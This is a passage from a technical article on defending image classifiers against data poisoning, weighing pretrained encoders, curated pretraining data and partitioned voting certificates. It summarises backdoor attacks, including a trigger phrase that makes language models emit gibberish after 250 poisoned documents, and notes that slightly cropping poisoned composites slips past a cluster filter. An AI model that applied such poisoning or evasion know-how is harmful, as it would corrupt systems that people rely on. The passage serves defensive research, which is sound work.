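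The best evidence comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, using 72 models trained for the study with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The share can still matter for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a language model's overall loss of quality follows a power law in the poisoned share.

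Image encoders may not follow this pattern as closely. Carlini and Terzis's attack succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned pairs among 3 million, but only 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million. The additional clean data seems to have given some protection, even against five times as many poisoned pairs.

The method of attack also matters a lot. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) tested a well-known backdoor called SSL-Backdoor on four kinds of contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the backdoor succeeded only about 13% to 39% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the pretraining data contained many clean images of the target class, "truck", which interfered with the backdoor. But Liu, Jia and Gong reached 96.5% at the same poisoning rate with "airplane", another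 CIFAR-10 class, although their patch covered about a tenth of the image. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports success rates above 50% with only 0.2% of the data poisoned. Weak results from one attack are therefore poor evidence that an encoder is safe.

### An encoder older than the labelled data

Liu and colleagues, who applied bagging to the CLIP probes, assume that no attacker interfered with CLIP's training. They acknowledge that attackers can poison encoders, but write that "security/privacy of pre-trained encoders is beyond the scope of our work". Three of the four had also developed PoisonedEncoder, so they limited the study deliberately.

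The assumption is easier to accept if the encoder is older than the labelled data. Suppose a company published an encoder in 2021 and a defender starts collecting labelled photographs in 2026. The new photographs can't alter the encoder, so the certificate covers every attacker whose only access is through those photographs, as long as the defender doesn't use them to choose between encoders.

The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who planted images on the web before 2021, but that attacker has a harder task. PoisonedEncoder requires the exact test image and some photographs of the wrong class, though not the defender's labelled training set. Someone planning years ahead would have to guess both. A backdoor makes this easier, because it works on any image that carries the patch. A popular encoder is also an attractive target. Liu, Jia and Gong attacked three tasks through one encoder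 about as successfully as they had attacked each one alone, using 1% poisoned images for each task.

One encoder may also be easier to vet than thousands of contributors. The defender can check that the downloaded file matches the publisher's and find out where the pretraining data came from. Finding a backdoor is harder, because a poisoned encoder performs normally on ordinary images.

Researchers have proposed checks that run on each test image. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's features with those of independently trained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. Well-trained encoders tend to give similar features to the same pairs of images, so a mismatch suggests tampering. The defender must already trust the reference encoders and could train the probes on one of them instead, so the method is most useful when the suspect encoder is better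 suited to the task. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) needs no reference encoder or extra data, and flags an image when its features form more than one cluster.

Neither method certifies that the encoder is clean, but a defender can combine either one with a certified vote, as long as the defender sets up the check without the suspect labelled data. The check then depends only on the test image and fixed networks, so changes to the labelled data can't affect whether it rejects an image.

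### Curating the pretraining data

A defender with enough resources could pretrain an encoder on data from trusted sources. Smaller datasets are easier to inspect, but they usually give weaker features, which lowers accuracy and narrows the vote margin. The certificate would still cover only the labelled data, and the defender would have to trust whoever selected the pretraining images.

Large datasets depend on automatic selection, which is designed mainly for quality. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three common pipelines. LAION keeps web images whose captions match them according to CLIP, which yields 5.85 billion pairs. DataComp starts from 12.8 billion candidate pairs and compares ways of filtering them. DINOv2's pipeline starts from trusted collections such as ImageNet and adds similar images from a pool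 of 1.2 billion, for a total of 142 million. Gupta and Passerone warn that all three depend on unvetted outside data. An attacker could make a poisoned image resemble an ImageNet photograph, and the similarity search might then select it.

Filters that look for poison can fail when the attacker or the encoder changes. Liu, Jia and Gong tried removing suspicious clusters of similar images, which stopped the basic form of their attack. When they cropped the images slightly before joining them, the filter missed nearly all the composites. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses pretrained encoders to find poisoned image–caption pairs. It found every poisoned pair from the BadCLIP++ attack with one version of CLIP, but only 1% with another. For a different attack, a similar change of encoder raised detection from zero to 99.6%. Against three other attacks, *TraceGuard* found all the poison with every encoder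 tested.

Another possibility is to clean the encoder after training. Liu, Jia and Gong continued training a poisoned encoder on clean images, which made the attack less successful without lowering accuracy. But this requires a large collection of clean images and doesn't prove that the attack is gone.

### A separate encoder for each partition

The defender can avoid needing a trusted encoder by also splitting the pretraining data. Each partition then holds some of the pretraining images and some of the labelled ones, and its base classifier uses an encoder trained only on that partition. A poisoned image of either kind can change only one vote, so DPA's certificate covers both, with the same limit of k/2 changes in total.

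Training separate encoders on small subsamples brings back the loss of accuracy that made a shared encoder attractive. Liu, Jia and Gong trained 100 encoders, each on a random subsample of 500 unlabelled images, and had the resulting classifiers vote on STL10. The success rate of the PoisonedEncoder attack fell to zero, but much of the accuracy was lost too.

| Pretraining images | Accuracy, one shared encoder | Accuracy, 100 encoders |
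|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.5% | 43.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 63.7% | 41.5% |

The success rate of zero was measured, not certified. With 1% of the images poisoned, about 99% of the subsamples contain at least one composite. The bagging formula can certify at most about 69 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, even with a unanimous vote, and the attack used 500. The attack may have failed because each encoder was trained on an average of about five composites, too few to learn the attacker's association. Encoders trained on 500 images may also have learned too little overall for the attack to work.

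Web-scale data would allow larger partitions. Splitting CLIP's 400 million pairs into 100 partitions would leave four million in each, slightly more than the dataset that Carlini and Terzis poisoned with three pairs. An encoder trained on one partition would have far less data than CLIP but far more than 500 images. The vote could certify at most 50 changes among the 400 million pairs, and every new image would have to pass through all 100 encoders.

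### Several encoders from different sources

A less demanding compromise is to divide the partitions among several published encoders. With k = 1,000 and five encoders, each encoder serves 200 partitions, so an attacker who controls one encoder controls 200 votes. If all 1,000 classifiers initially agree, the attacker can change the result to 800 votes against 200. That lead of 600 still withstands about 300 changes to the labelled data.

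For M encoders with equal numbers of partitions, a unanimous vote that must survive one compromised encoder can certify at most

$$\frac{k}{2}\left(1-\frac{2}{M}\right)$$

changes to the labelled data. Two encoders give no protection, because the attacker could produce a tie. Three reduce the limit to a third of k/2, and ten reduce it to four fifths. The actual certificate will be smaller if the classifiers disagree.

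This scheme also lowers accuracy, because some partitions must use encoders weaker than the best one available. The loss may be small if all the encoders separate the classes well. Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement between encoders with different designs and training methods, which should help keep the vote margin wide.

The formula assumes that the attacker controls only one encoder. But encoders from different organisations may have trained on many of the same web pages, so one set of poisoned images could reach several of them. LAION also uses CLIP to choose its pairs, so an attacker who tampered with CLIP could influence which images later encoders learn from. The assumption is more plausible when the encoders were trained on separate sources, which using encoders from different organisations does not guarantee.

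### Test images in the pretraining data

Web-scale pretraining data may also contain the benchmark's test images. CIFAR-10 and STL10 are older than CLIP, so copies of their photographs could have been on the web when OpenAI collected its data. An encoder trained on a test image, perhaps with a caption naming the object, may classify it more easily than a new photograph. The certificate remains valid for that image, but the reported accuracy and average certified size could be higher than they would be on new images.

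According to Gupta and Passerone, DINOv2's pipeline removes images that overlap with test and validation sets. This helps only for the test sets that the pipeline checks. FCert's experiments with DINOv2 included tieredImageNet, whose test images come from ImageNet, one of DINOv2's starting collections. Removing ImageNet's official test images may therefore leave some of tieredImageNet's test images in the pretraining data.

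A calculation bounds how much exact overlap could raise the reported accuracy. Let A be that accuracy and o the share of test images that the encoder has seen. In the worst case, the vote gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the others is (A − o)/(1 − o). For the bagged CLIP probes on Tiny-ImageNet, which have a reported accuracy of 62.9%, a 5% overlap would mean a worst-case accuracy of 60.9% on the unseen images.

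The overlap would have to be 60% on Tiny-ImageNet, 79% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on STL10 to explain the whole advantage over a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Overlap that large is unlikely, so most of the accuracy gain should carry over to new photographs of the same kind. The calculation doesn't limit overlap's effect on the average certified size, because images the encoder has seen could have unusually wide vote margins. A defender can measure both effects by testing the vote on photographs taken after the encoder's release.
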